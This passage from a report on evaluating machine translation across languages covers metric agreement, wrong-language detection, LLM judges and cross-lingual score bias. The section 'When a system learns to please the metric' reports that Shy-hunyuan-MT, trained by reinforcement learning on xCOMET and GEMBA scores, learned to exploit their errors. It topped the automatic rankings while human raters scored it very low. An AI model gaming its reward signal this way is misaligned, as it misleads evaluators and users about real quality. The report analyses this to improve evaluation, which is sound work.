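| Marathi | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Maasai | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bhojpuri | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Agreement among the five metrics was lowest in Marathi, Maasai and Bhojpuri. In Marathi, the disagreement comes almost entirely from xCOMET, since the other four metrics agree with one another about as well as they do in Czech. In Maasai and Bhojpuri, all five diverge, so at least some must be badly wrong. High agreement is weaker evidence that the metrics are right, because trained metrics are trained on similar ratings and can share a mistake.

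The organisers used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because of the low agreement in those languages. They could not use chrF++ for Marathi, which had no human reference. Their rule for languages without references was to leave out CometKiwi, so xCOMET kept its full weight in the Marathi ranking although its scores agreed with those of no other metric.

Later human ratings allow a check on chrF++. Across the 18 Bhojpuri systems that people rated, the published tables give a rank correlation of about 0.83 between chrF++ and human scores. That is respectable, but chrF++ failed to separate two systems that people rated very differently. Their chrF++ scores were 28.9 and 28.8, and their human scores were 59.6 and 1.7. The lower-rated system may have written Hindi, which shares its script and many words with Bhojpuri. In Maasai the correlation is about 0.3, though the human scores are themselves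 doubtful.

### When a system learns to please the metric

The system with the human score of 1.7 was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model from Tencent. It came first in the automatic ranking for all the other language pairs, but Kocmi and colleagues report in the final results that human raters disagreed with that ranking. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the raters scored highest overall.

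| Target language (from English) | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | +4.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | −1.6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | −5.9 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | −8.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | −14.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | −57.4 |

The likely explanation is how its developers trained it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several translations of a text, programs score them, and training makes the model more likely to write the ones that scored well. The scoring programs were a large version of xCOMET and the GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. WMT's ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and GEMBA running on other models.

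A metric's score is s = q + b, where q is the translation's true quality and b is the metric's error. Suppose the metric correctly scores one translation at 80, but gives another translation with a true quality of 75 a score of 85 because it overrates the wording by 10 points. Training then favors the second translation. Over millions of such comparisons, the model learns to translate better, because q is part of s, but it also learns which wordings the metric overrates. A metric of the same family then overrates the finished system.

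The training did improve real quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT got the best human score among open models of up to 20 billion parameters in ten language pairs. But the automatic ranking was most misleading in the languages with less data. Human scores fell 24 points from Czech to Icelandic for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 11 for Gemini, while the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in both languages. Part of that drop reflects a small model's weaker Icelandic, but the metrics still failed to rank it below Gemini.

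A developer can produce the same effect without training, by generating many translations and keeping the one a metric scores highest. Eleven WMT25 teams reported using a variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate using the others as references and keeps the one with the best average. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidates two at a time in all 23 language directions and submitted the winner of the vote (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*).

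Anyone comparing systems should therefore check which metrics the developers used in building them, and score the systems with a different kind of metric. Averaging several metrics helps less than it might seem, because trained metrics correlate with one another and developers have also used LLM judges as training signals.

### Wrong-language output

Kocmi and colleagues checked every WMT25 system's translations for wrong-language output using fastText, a program that identifies the language of a text. They flagged a system if fastText detected the wrong language in more than 10% of its texts.

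| Target language | Systems flagged | What fastText or the organisers found |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Latin script | 13 | mostly Croatian or Bosnian |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 9 | other related languages, or Latin letters |
| Kannada | 6 | passages in the script used for Hindi |
| Marathi | 6 | mixed or mostly Hindi |

Many of the Serbian alarms were false. When the organisers converted the same texts to Cyrillic, fastText recognised them as Serbian. But the Marathi and Kannada alarms were real. Language identification thus has its own bias against languages with close relatives, which are also the languages in which systems are most likely to drift into another language.

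The organisers also tested whether CometKiwi rewards a system for copying the English source instead of translating it. Since it has no reference and no label for the target language, a perfect copy might look like a perfect match in meaning. They built artificial outputs from pieces of the source and the human translation:

| Artificial output | CometKiwi score |
|---|---|
| full human translation | 0.55 |
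| first quarter copied from the source, the rest translated | 0.46 |
| first quarter missing, the rest translated | 0.46 |
| first half copied, the rest translated | 0.38 |
| first half missing, the rest translated | 0.41 |
| full copy of the source | 0.23 |

Copied text scored about as low as missing text, so the fear was unfounded for this metric and this kind of failure. The experiment does not show what happens when a system writes fluently in a neighbouring language, or when a different metric is used.

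xCOMET failed badly in a case from October 2026. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, trained a small model on its own translations into Odia. The training went wrong, and 99% of its outputs contained no Odia script at all; most were in English. A large version of xCOMET nevertheless gave these outputs between 29.6 and 42.3 out of 100. The same model before this training, which did produce some Odia, had scored about 20. chrF++ fell from 7.2 to 0.5 on one of the two test sets, so the overlap metric caught what the trained metric missed. Bathla and colleagues declared the xCOMET figures invalid and left them out of their results table.

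Egyptian Arabic is harder, because the wrong variety uses the same script and shares much of the vocabulary. The trained metrics gave their best scores to WMT25 systems that the raters had rejected for writing Modern Standard Arabic:

| System | Human score | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 |
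| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 |
| Wenyiil | 1.4 | 0.650 | 0.337 | −6.4 |

All three trained metrics ranked the two systems that the raters rejected above the three they accepted. xCOMET and MetricX compared the outputs with a human translation that the raters had scored highest of all, so a bad reference does not explain the reversal. The metrics were probably trained on ratings of formal Arabic, or they score only meaning and ignore which variety of Arabic the text uses. An evaluator who had only these scores would have recommended the two rejected systems to an Egyptian publisher.

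### Met-BOUQuET and correcting for the language

Alastruey and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale with Met-BOUQuET, their collection of human ratings. It covers 161 translation directions, 118 of which do not involve English. About 30% of its scores are very low, so it contains many of the failures that tests on major languages lack. The team stopped rating several directions with extremely low-resource languages after the first batch, because more than 80% of the translations had received the lowest score.

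In the next table, "lower" means languages with fewer than 50 million sentence pairs, including some that most researchers would call mid-resource. Each figure is an average rank correlation between the raters and whichever version of the metric did best.

| Metric | Both languages high | Lower into high | High into lower | Both lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
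| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CometKiwi | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

chrF++ is mediocre everywhere, while the trained metrics start well ahead of it and lose most of their lead. Between two lower-resource languages xCOMET has no advantage left and CometKiwi does worse than chrF++. BLASER 3 holds up best, but its developers ran this comparison, and they had trained it partly on ratings from the same collection. It also keeps its encoder fixed during training, whereas xCOMET and MetricX retrain theirs on ratings from a few languages. Alastruey and colleagues think that this retraining weakens those metrics in all the others.

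Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) also named the diversity of languages as a major unsolved challenge for metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. WMT26 has since published its own findings on metrics, which *Hy-MT3* cites with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

To deal with wrong-language output, Alastruey and colleagues multiplied each score by a second number, the confidence of a language-identification program called GlotLID that the text is in the requested language:

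adjusted score = metric score × confidence

If a metric gives 0.8 to a fluent Swahili text that should be in Maasai, and GlotLID is only 5% confident that the text is Maasai, the adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. MetricX scores must be converted first, because lower scores are better. The adjustment raised the average correlation of CometKiwi from 0.35 to 0.40 and of BLASER 3 from 0.47 to 0.52. Its effect was largest for translation from a high-resource into a lower-resource language, where the best correlation among metrics that don't use a reference rose from 0.32 to 0.47. It changed almost nothing for translation between high-resource languages. It slightly lowered the correlation of chrF++, presumably because text in the wrong language already shares little with the reference.

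The correction can distort comparisons between languages. If GlotLID gives a perfect Serbian text a 60% probability of being Serbian and 40% of being Croatian, the text would lose two fifths of its score, while a perfect Japanese text would lose nothing. It is worth testing GlotLID on a few hundred human-written sentences in each language before applying the correction. If it often gives the correct language a low probability, the evaluator can report the share of wrong-language texts separately and leave the quality score unadjusted.

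It does not help with Egyptian Arabic either. Translation from English into Egyptian Arabic had one of the lowest correlations in the collection. At present, only a reader can make that judgement reliably.

### Reading a trained metric against chrF

Trained metrics and overlap metrics tend to fail on different texts, so an unusual gap between their scores can reveal a fault that neither score would show alone. Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) routinely checked for such gaps in *AfriScience-MT*. They had professional translators translate summaries of 230 scientific papers into six African languages, then tested translation systems on them with SSA-COMET as the main metric and chrF as a second. They treated a high COMET score with a low chrF score as a warning sign of text that reads fluently but is not a translation of the source.

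When Abdulmumin and colleagues gave TranslateGemma, an open translation model, a more elaborate prompt with ten examples, its average COMET score rose but its chrF fell from 32.9 to 12.2. Two other open models showed the same pattern. Judged by COMET alone, the new prompt looked like an improvement. The researchers concluded that it had led the models to produce fluent text that was unfaithful to the source, and they advised readers to trust the plain prompt's results for those three models.

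A different bug produced the opposite pattern when one model began to write every sentence twice in its translations into English. For translations from Luganda, its COMET score fell from 63.9 to 21.9, but its chrF score fell only from 47.0 to 44.9 because all the right letter sequences were still there. A spot check of the output had revealed the fault, which chrF scores alone would not have shown.

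The check is particularly useful here because SSA-COMET has not been tested in half of the dataset's languages. Li and colleagues collected no ratings for Luganda or Northern Sotho, and they excluded Zulu from testing. Scores for longer texts are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 without examples averaged 65.0 on single sentences and 48.3 on whole documents, but SSA-COMET was trained on single sentences, so the drop could come from either worse translation or less accurate scoring of long texts.

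The usual difference between COMET and chrF scores varies by language, so no fixed number of points counts as large. The researchers' best open model scored about 67 on COMET and 17.5 on chrF when translating into Yoruba, but about 66 on both when translating into Zulu. A threshold of about 50 points would flag even good Yoruba translations. Yoruba's low chrF score may be due to differences in tone marks or in how accented letters are stored. Evaluators should compare a system's difference with those of other systems in the same language and, if it is unusual, have a speaker read twenty of the system's outputs.

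## Language models as judges

Li and colleagues needed more than 63,000 human ratings to build SSA-COMET, which scores only translations. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade text. It needs no such ratings and can score a translation, a summary or a poem in any language it can read, so evaluators can also use it in languages where nobody has checked its scores.

### How a judge gives a score

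In direct scoring, the judge reads one text and returns a number, often from 1 to 5. GEMBA-ESA, a version of the GEMBA judge, follows the same steps as a human rater under ESA.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Evaluators often turn many such verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

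1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The rating depends on the opponents, so a system can top the list in Odia because the others write very poor Odia. Elo ratings therefore help someone choose a system for Odia but don't measure the gap between Odia and Hindi.

In rubric scoring, the judge scores several defined qualities separately. Judges tend to do better on concrete questions than on vague ones. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example from Sitaram and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to judge summaries. They measured its agreement with people using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on whether a summary assumed someone's gender and 0.03 on overall quality.

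Whatever the format, an evaluator has other choices to make:

- Judge model. Models tend to overrate their own writing. In a small language this is hard to avoid, because the few models that can judge it are often the ones that wrote the text.
- Order. Devine, another author in the survey, had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times in shuffled order. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept their rank in all five trials.
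- Reference. A judge can work without a reference answer, but one may help. Doddapaneni and colleagues' judges for six languages agreed with GPT-4o's scores at a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with a reference and 0.63 to 0.68 without. That is agreement with another judge, though, and not with people.
- Prompt language. The instructions can be in English or in the language of the text.
- Number of judges. Several models can vote, which costs more and helps only if they make different mistakes.

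### The case for judges

Evaluators of open-ended writing have few alternatives to language model judges. Two good letters to a landlord may share hardly any words, so metrics that measure word overlap are of little use, and most learned metrics were trained only on rated translations.

In translation, strong judges have also overtaken trained metrics, at least in some languages. For Cohere's report on its North Small Translate model, Kocmi and colleagues compared metrics with the company's own human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in 10 languages. They counted how often a metric agreed with people that one translation was better than another or that the two were tied.

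| Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge, scoring fluency and accuracy separately | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, giving one score | 50.6% |
| xCOMET | 44.9% |
| spBLEU | 43.7% |

xCOMET barely beat spBLEU, an overlap metric. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that serious errors have become rare in high-resource languages, so xCOMET's score differences now reflect its taste in words more than real faults. They also conclude that MetricX no longer tracks human ratings well, but for that they rely on the WMT25 findings, since MetricX was not in their own comparison. They do not name the 10 languages. Their model supports no language of sub-Saharan Africa, so the result probably says little about Hausa. There is some evidence for African languages too: Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched SSA-COMET in Li and colleagues' tests.

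Cohere also ran into the weakness of judges when it used a judge's scores as the reward in one stage of training. Translation got worse in a few low-resource languages, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor ability in those languages. Average quality barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0, so the average alone didn't show the decline. Cohere then needed another round of training aimed at the problem languages.

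### GPT-4's high scores

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of a language model as a judge outside English. It compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements of summaries and other generated text in English and eight other languages. Most scoring scales ran from 0 to 2. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even where people disagreed or gave lower scores. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, human raters disagreed on 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or a 1.

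All nine languages are in class 4 or 5 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, the two highest-resource classes, although people often cite this as evidence about low-resource languages. The texts also came from an application that ran on GPT-4, so the judge was scoring its own output, and some of the high scores may reflect self-preference. Most of the texts were good, so even a lenient judge would often agree with people.

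Hada and colleagues also shuffled 10% of the words in each text to see whether GPT-4 would lower its score for how natural the language was. For documents written from a short prompt, GPT-4 never lowered the score in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 is less sensitive in these languages, or that word order is more flexible there. But Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so if their program used spaces to find words, it may have changed these texts very little.

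Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on languages with fewer resources in *PARIKSHA*. They collected 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in 10 Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half of them about local culture. The raters worked on smartphones for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. In the pairwise task, they also explained their choices aloud.

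In pairwise comparison, GPT-4's average kappa with human raters was 0.49, close to the 0.54 among the raters themselves. In direct scoring, its kappa fell to 0.31, and agreement was especially poor in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4 usually gave higher scores than people did. It also put its own answers at or near the top of most rankings, while people placed them lower.

Pairwise comparison was also unreliable in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, where agreement was very low, and 20 questions is a small sample for any one language. Still, GPT-4 was clearly better at choosing between two answers than at rating a single answer, and measuring a gap between languages requires rating.

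### How a lenient judge hides a gap

Suppose raters who know both languages well score a system's texts from 1 to 5. Their scores average 4.5 in a high-resource language and 2.5 in a low-resource one. An LLM judge scores the same texts.

| | High-resource language | Low-resource language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| LLM judge | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge's error | +0.1 | +1.4 | |

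Nearly two thirds of the gap has disappeared. A score of 3.9 suggests decent writing with a few flaws, but a recipient might have to reread a letter that scored 2.5.

The judge's error may also vary with the quality of the text, even when it puts the texts in the right order. Take three from the low-resource language:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
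| Judge's score | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Each extra point of human-rated quality adds only 0.4 to the judge's score. If an update raised the human average in this language from 2.5 to 3.5, the judge's gap would shrink from 0.7 to 0.3, and the developer might think the work was nearly done when the human average was still a full point short. Subtracting 1.4 from each of the judge's scores would not fix this, because it would correct text B but leave text A too high, at 2.1, and text C too low, at 2.9.

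This invented error has a realistic direction, though perhaps not a realistic size. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores differed by up to about half a point on a five-point scale and were generally higher for languages with less text on the web. The newer GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

### The same answers in 25 languages

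A judge that responds only to quality should give the same verdict on an answer and its exact translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 32B. The models graded the reference answers from five existing tests of question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue, covering 25 languages in total. These answers were presumed correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

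Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of language versions that got the same verdict, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The paper gives the average as about 0.3, but the figures in its main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

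That sounds dreadful, but kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every verdict is the same. If a judge accepts 98% of answers in every language, chance alone produces agreement of about 95%, which leaves almost no room to do better. The published acceptance rates and kappas make it possible to work back to roughly how often two languages got the same verdict:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Chance agreement | Actual agreement |
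|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers to questions | 98% | 0.14 | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 55% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 54% | 0.15 | 50% | 58% |

GPT-4o had the best kappa in the study, yet its verdicts on summaries differed between two languages about one time in five. GPT-3.5 had a far worse kappa but differed only about one time in 25. Llama 3.3 really was erratic on translations. An average kappa over all these cases mixes harmless disagreement with serious disagreement, so it isn't a good general measure of judge quality.

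Fu and Liu found that verdicts in Spanish and German matched the English ones fairly well, while Llama's verdicts on mathematics in Telugu agreed with its English verdicts no better than chance (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya, despite its multilingual training. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict raised kappa on one test from 0.25 to 0.32.

A majority vote of Aya, Llama and Qwen did better on summaries than the best single judge, with a kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.35. On answers to questions, the vote reached 0.32, well above Llama's 0.07 but below Qwen's 0.36. Voting is mainly useful when the evaluator does not know which judge is unreliable.

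A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge had a kappa of 0.55 and an accuracy of 56% on one test, and a kappa of 0.24 and an accuracy of 74% on another. Taking the majority verdict across the languages lowered accuracy on a test of cause and effect from 59% to 49%. A majority vote gives the wrong verdict when the judge misreads an answer in most of the languages.

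### A test with newer judges

The models in Fu and Liu's study date from 2024 or earlier. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, used GPT-5-mini as the judge. They had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. The judge then scored 100 conversations per model in each language. They reasoned that a judge that works equally well in all three languages should rank the six models in much the same order in each.

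For grammar, readability and fluency it did. For coherence, they report rank correlations around zero: −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that a judge's sense of how a conversation hangs together does not carry over between languages. But the average coherence scores they publish don't show this:

| Model that wrote the conversations | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
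|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is almost the same in every column. The same kind of rank correlation, calculated from these averages, is above 0.8 for each pair of languages. Chung and Freienthal may have used something other than the averages, but they do not explain the difference, so their main result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

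The models' ranking does change between languages on another of their measures, for which the judge tried to work out from each conversation which settings had produced it. Llama 3.3 came fourth in Estonian, first in Finnish and second in Hungarian. This could be due to errors by the judge, or Llama may follow Finnish instructions better. The researchers acknowledge that identical settings don't guarantee conversations of identical quality.

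They also compared six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, and found almost no difference between them. The comparison covered only Finnish, so it does not show whether any judge is more consistent across languages. They had human ratings only for Estonian, where three native speakers read 100 conversations and found them mostly coherent but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English.

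### The prompt and the judge

An evaluator who distrusts a judge can easily change the prompt. In October 2026, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro published *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, with more than a million scores from nine prompting methods, four judges and 27 languages. Eighteen of the languages were in the study's lowest resource group. The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, all with downloadable weights. As in Fu and Liu's study, the judges mostly graded human-written references.

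The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from combinations of the two, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. For example, writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised some scores and lowered others, depending on the judge. The table also shows the correlation with human ratings of translations involving African languages, which come from the collection behind SSA-COMET.

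| Judge | Average change in score | Change in Yoruba | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | −2.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | +0.76 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.20 | +0.03 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Translating the prompt into Yoruba lowered the scores Aya gave by more than two points on a five-point scale, even though the texts had not changed. Gemma's scores rose, which partly corrected an oddly low starting point. With a plain English prompt, it had given correct reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of the drop in scores.

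No prompt was best for every purpose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the steadiest scores across languages, but not consistently the best agreement with people. Telling the judge to act as an expert in the task and language gave the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.48, although two of the three sets of ratings were for English texts. Translating the text into English before judging it gave the lowest, 0.32, probably because translation can fix the clumsy grammar that the judge is supposed to notice.

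None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on low-resource languages. Newer judges are better at ranking translations in the languages Cohere examined, and may well have improved in Yoruba too. But Zhou and colleagues' results and Cohere's trouble in training are both recent, so it is too early to assume the problem is solved.

### What researchers check

The 2026 survey examined how carefully researchers use LLM judges. It was based on a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource work.

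- 26 used a GPT model as a judge, and 10 used nothing else.
- 15 relied on a single family of models.
- 19 included at least one language in classes 0 to 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. The only languages of sub-Saharan Africa were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.
- 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language.

The last figure is better than one might expect, but the checks were often in the wrong language. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no comparison with human ratings, and three of those evaluated text in low-resource languages. In one, Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on its multilingual ability. The search relied on words such as "multilingual" and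 "low-resource" in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed papers that name a single language.

The survey recommends validating a judge in every language where it will be used, having people rate at least a small part of the output, and using a judge only where no existing metric works as well. Where references exist, evaluators should still calculate chrF, because it can catch text in the wrong language variety. A judge may not penalize such text; in one of the surveyed papers, Raju and colleagues noticed that judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. The survey also recommends considering culture separately from language, since a judge that handles Telugu text well may still misjudge a description of a Telugu wedding.

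Their checklist for authors and reviewers turns this advice into questions. The most useful ones for a language gap are these:

- In which languages did you compare the judge with people, and in which did you not?
- Did you report results for more than one judge?
- How uncertain is the score in each language?
- Who were the human raters, and how well did they know the language and the subject?

A paper could answer all of these and still have a biased judge, but its readers would at least know which scores to doubt.

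### Judges trained for many languages

Some researchers train a judge instead of prompting a general model. Pokharel and Agrawal (2025) did this for 115 languages in *MTQ-Eval*, without human ratings. They labelled human-translated passages from Belebele, a reading test built on FLORES-200, as good, and made a bad copy of each by swapping three to six words. They then trained two small open models, versions of Llama and Aya, to prefer the right label to the wrong one.

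They tested the judges on other passages damaged in the same way. The table gives the correlation between each judge's labels and the correct labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Llama before | Llama after | Aya before | Aya after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 3 to 5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Classes 0 to 2 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Training helped most where help was least needed. In the low-resource languages, both judges stayed close to guessing, and Aya got worse.

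Even a good result on this test would not mean much for real text. Language models drift into a neighbouring language, write phrases that sound translated, or state falsehoods in perfect grammar, but they rarely put words in random order. None of the training examples contain those first three errors. Some languages also allow many word orders, so a swapped sentence may still be acceptable. Pokharel and Agrawal left out seven languages, including Japanese and Basque, because word order matters less in them or spaces do not reliably separate words. The "good" passages also inherit any faults in the FLORES translations. Human judgements covered only 20 sentences in each of ten languages, and Icelandic was the only low-resource one. On Icelandic, the Llama judge scored −0.23 and the Aya judge 0.33, but 20 sentences are too few to tell the judges apart with any confidence.

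Training judges on fewer languages may work better. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained judges for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. According to the survey, these judges usually beat much larger models that were only prompted, and a separate judge for each language did better than one trained on all six. Their correlation with human scores still ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on model and language.

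## Comparing scores between languages

Researchers usually validate a metric or a judge one language at a time. For instance, Alastruey and colleagues averaged the correlations they had calculated within each translation direction on Met-BOUQuET. Such an average cannot show whether 70 points in Hausa represent the same quality as 70 points in French.

Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, mostly ranked answers correctly in English and Ukrainian but gave much higher scores in Ukrainian. Given a better and a worse answer to the same question, the model scored the better one higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. When the researchers set a single pass mark for all languages, in the middle of the range of scores, 23% of the answers passed in English and 67% of the same answers passed in Ukrainian. One question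 asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

### How a metric learns different scales

A trained metric can learn a different scale for each language from its training data. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings from past WMT competitions that developers use to train COMET. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.51 for German to Czech and 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. These averages depend on which systems entered and who rated them, but COMET can learn that Bengali translations tend to score high and give new ones higher scores regardless of their quality.

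To test this, the researchers retrained COMET after deleting part of the ratings for one language pair. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese ratings raised the average score of a fixed set of Chinese translations from 0.770 to 0.789, while removing the highest-rated quarter lowered it to 0.751. Both language pairs in the experiment had plenty of data, so the effect is not limited to low-resource languages.

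Reward models and LLM judges seem to acquire their scoring scales in another way. Across Zhou and colleagues' 23 languages, reward models gave higher scores in languages where the text was more surprising to the underlying language model, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Models may score text higher when they are less able to judge its quality in that language. This cannot explain all of the difference, because within a single language the more surprising chat answers tended to get lower scores, and language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for surprise.

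### Translations with a known number of errors

Measuring cross-lingual scoring bias directly requires texts of equal quality in several languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) creates them by damaging good translations by a known amount. It starts with 102 English sentences from FLORES and their translations into Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4o then inserts one major error at a time into a translation by adding information, omitting information, mistranslating a phrase or leaving a phrase in English. It does this separately for the first and second half of each sentence, which gives up to eight damaged versions per translation.

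Native speakers then rejected versions in which the marked change was not a real error or GPT-4o had also changed the rest of the sentence. This left between 753 and 782 of at most 816 versions per language. A program combined non-overlapping errors to make translations with up to five errors, and the undamaged translation was used as the version with no errors. Under MQM, a translation with three major errors gets a penalty of 15 in any of the nine languages.

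An unbiased metric would give translations with the same number of errors about the same average score in every language. These are the averages for five of the nine:

| Target language | COMET, one error | COMET, five errors | xCOMET, one error | xCOMET, five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 64.4 | 91.5 | 55.0 |
| French | 86.5 | 64.8 | 82.2 | 30.0 |
| Japanese | 92.6 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 31.9 |
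| Lao | 88.2 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 21.0 |
| Sinhala | 92.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 20.3 |

COMET gives Sinhala sentences with five errors a score of 79.6, almost the same as French sentences with two (80.4). xCOMET gives German sentences with four errors 66.1, more than it gives Lao sentences with one. The direction of the bias depends on the metric. Among sentences with five errors, Sinhala has the highest COMET average of all nine languages but the lowest xCOMET average. Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges are lenient in lower-resource languages therefore does not hold for every kind of metric, and an evaluator cannot predict the direction of the bias from how much text is available in a language.

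*XQ-MEval* sums up such differences with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the language averages ÷ their mean

With one error, the nine COMET averages have a mean of 89.6 and a standard deviation of 2.25, so the coefficient of variation is 2.5%. It would be zero if all languages had the same average. The last two columns below express the bias as a number of errors. Each is the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages, divided by the average drop in score from one extra error.

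| Metric | Coefficient, one error | Coefficient, five errors | Range between languages, one error | Range between languages, five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022) | 2.51% | 7.61% | 1.4 errors | 3.6 errors |
| xCOMET | 9.95% | 28.67% | 2.4 errors | 3.0 errors |
| MetricX (2023) | 22.80% | 24.03% | 1.5 errors | 4.6 errors |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 2.38% | 3.76% | 1.1 errors | 1.3 errors |

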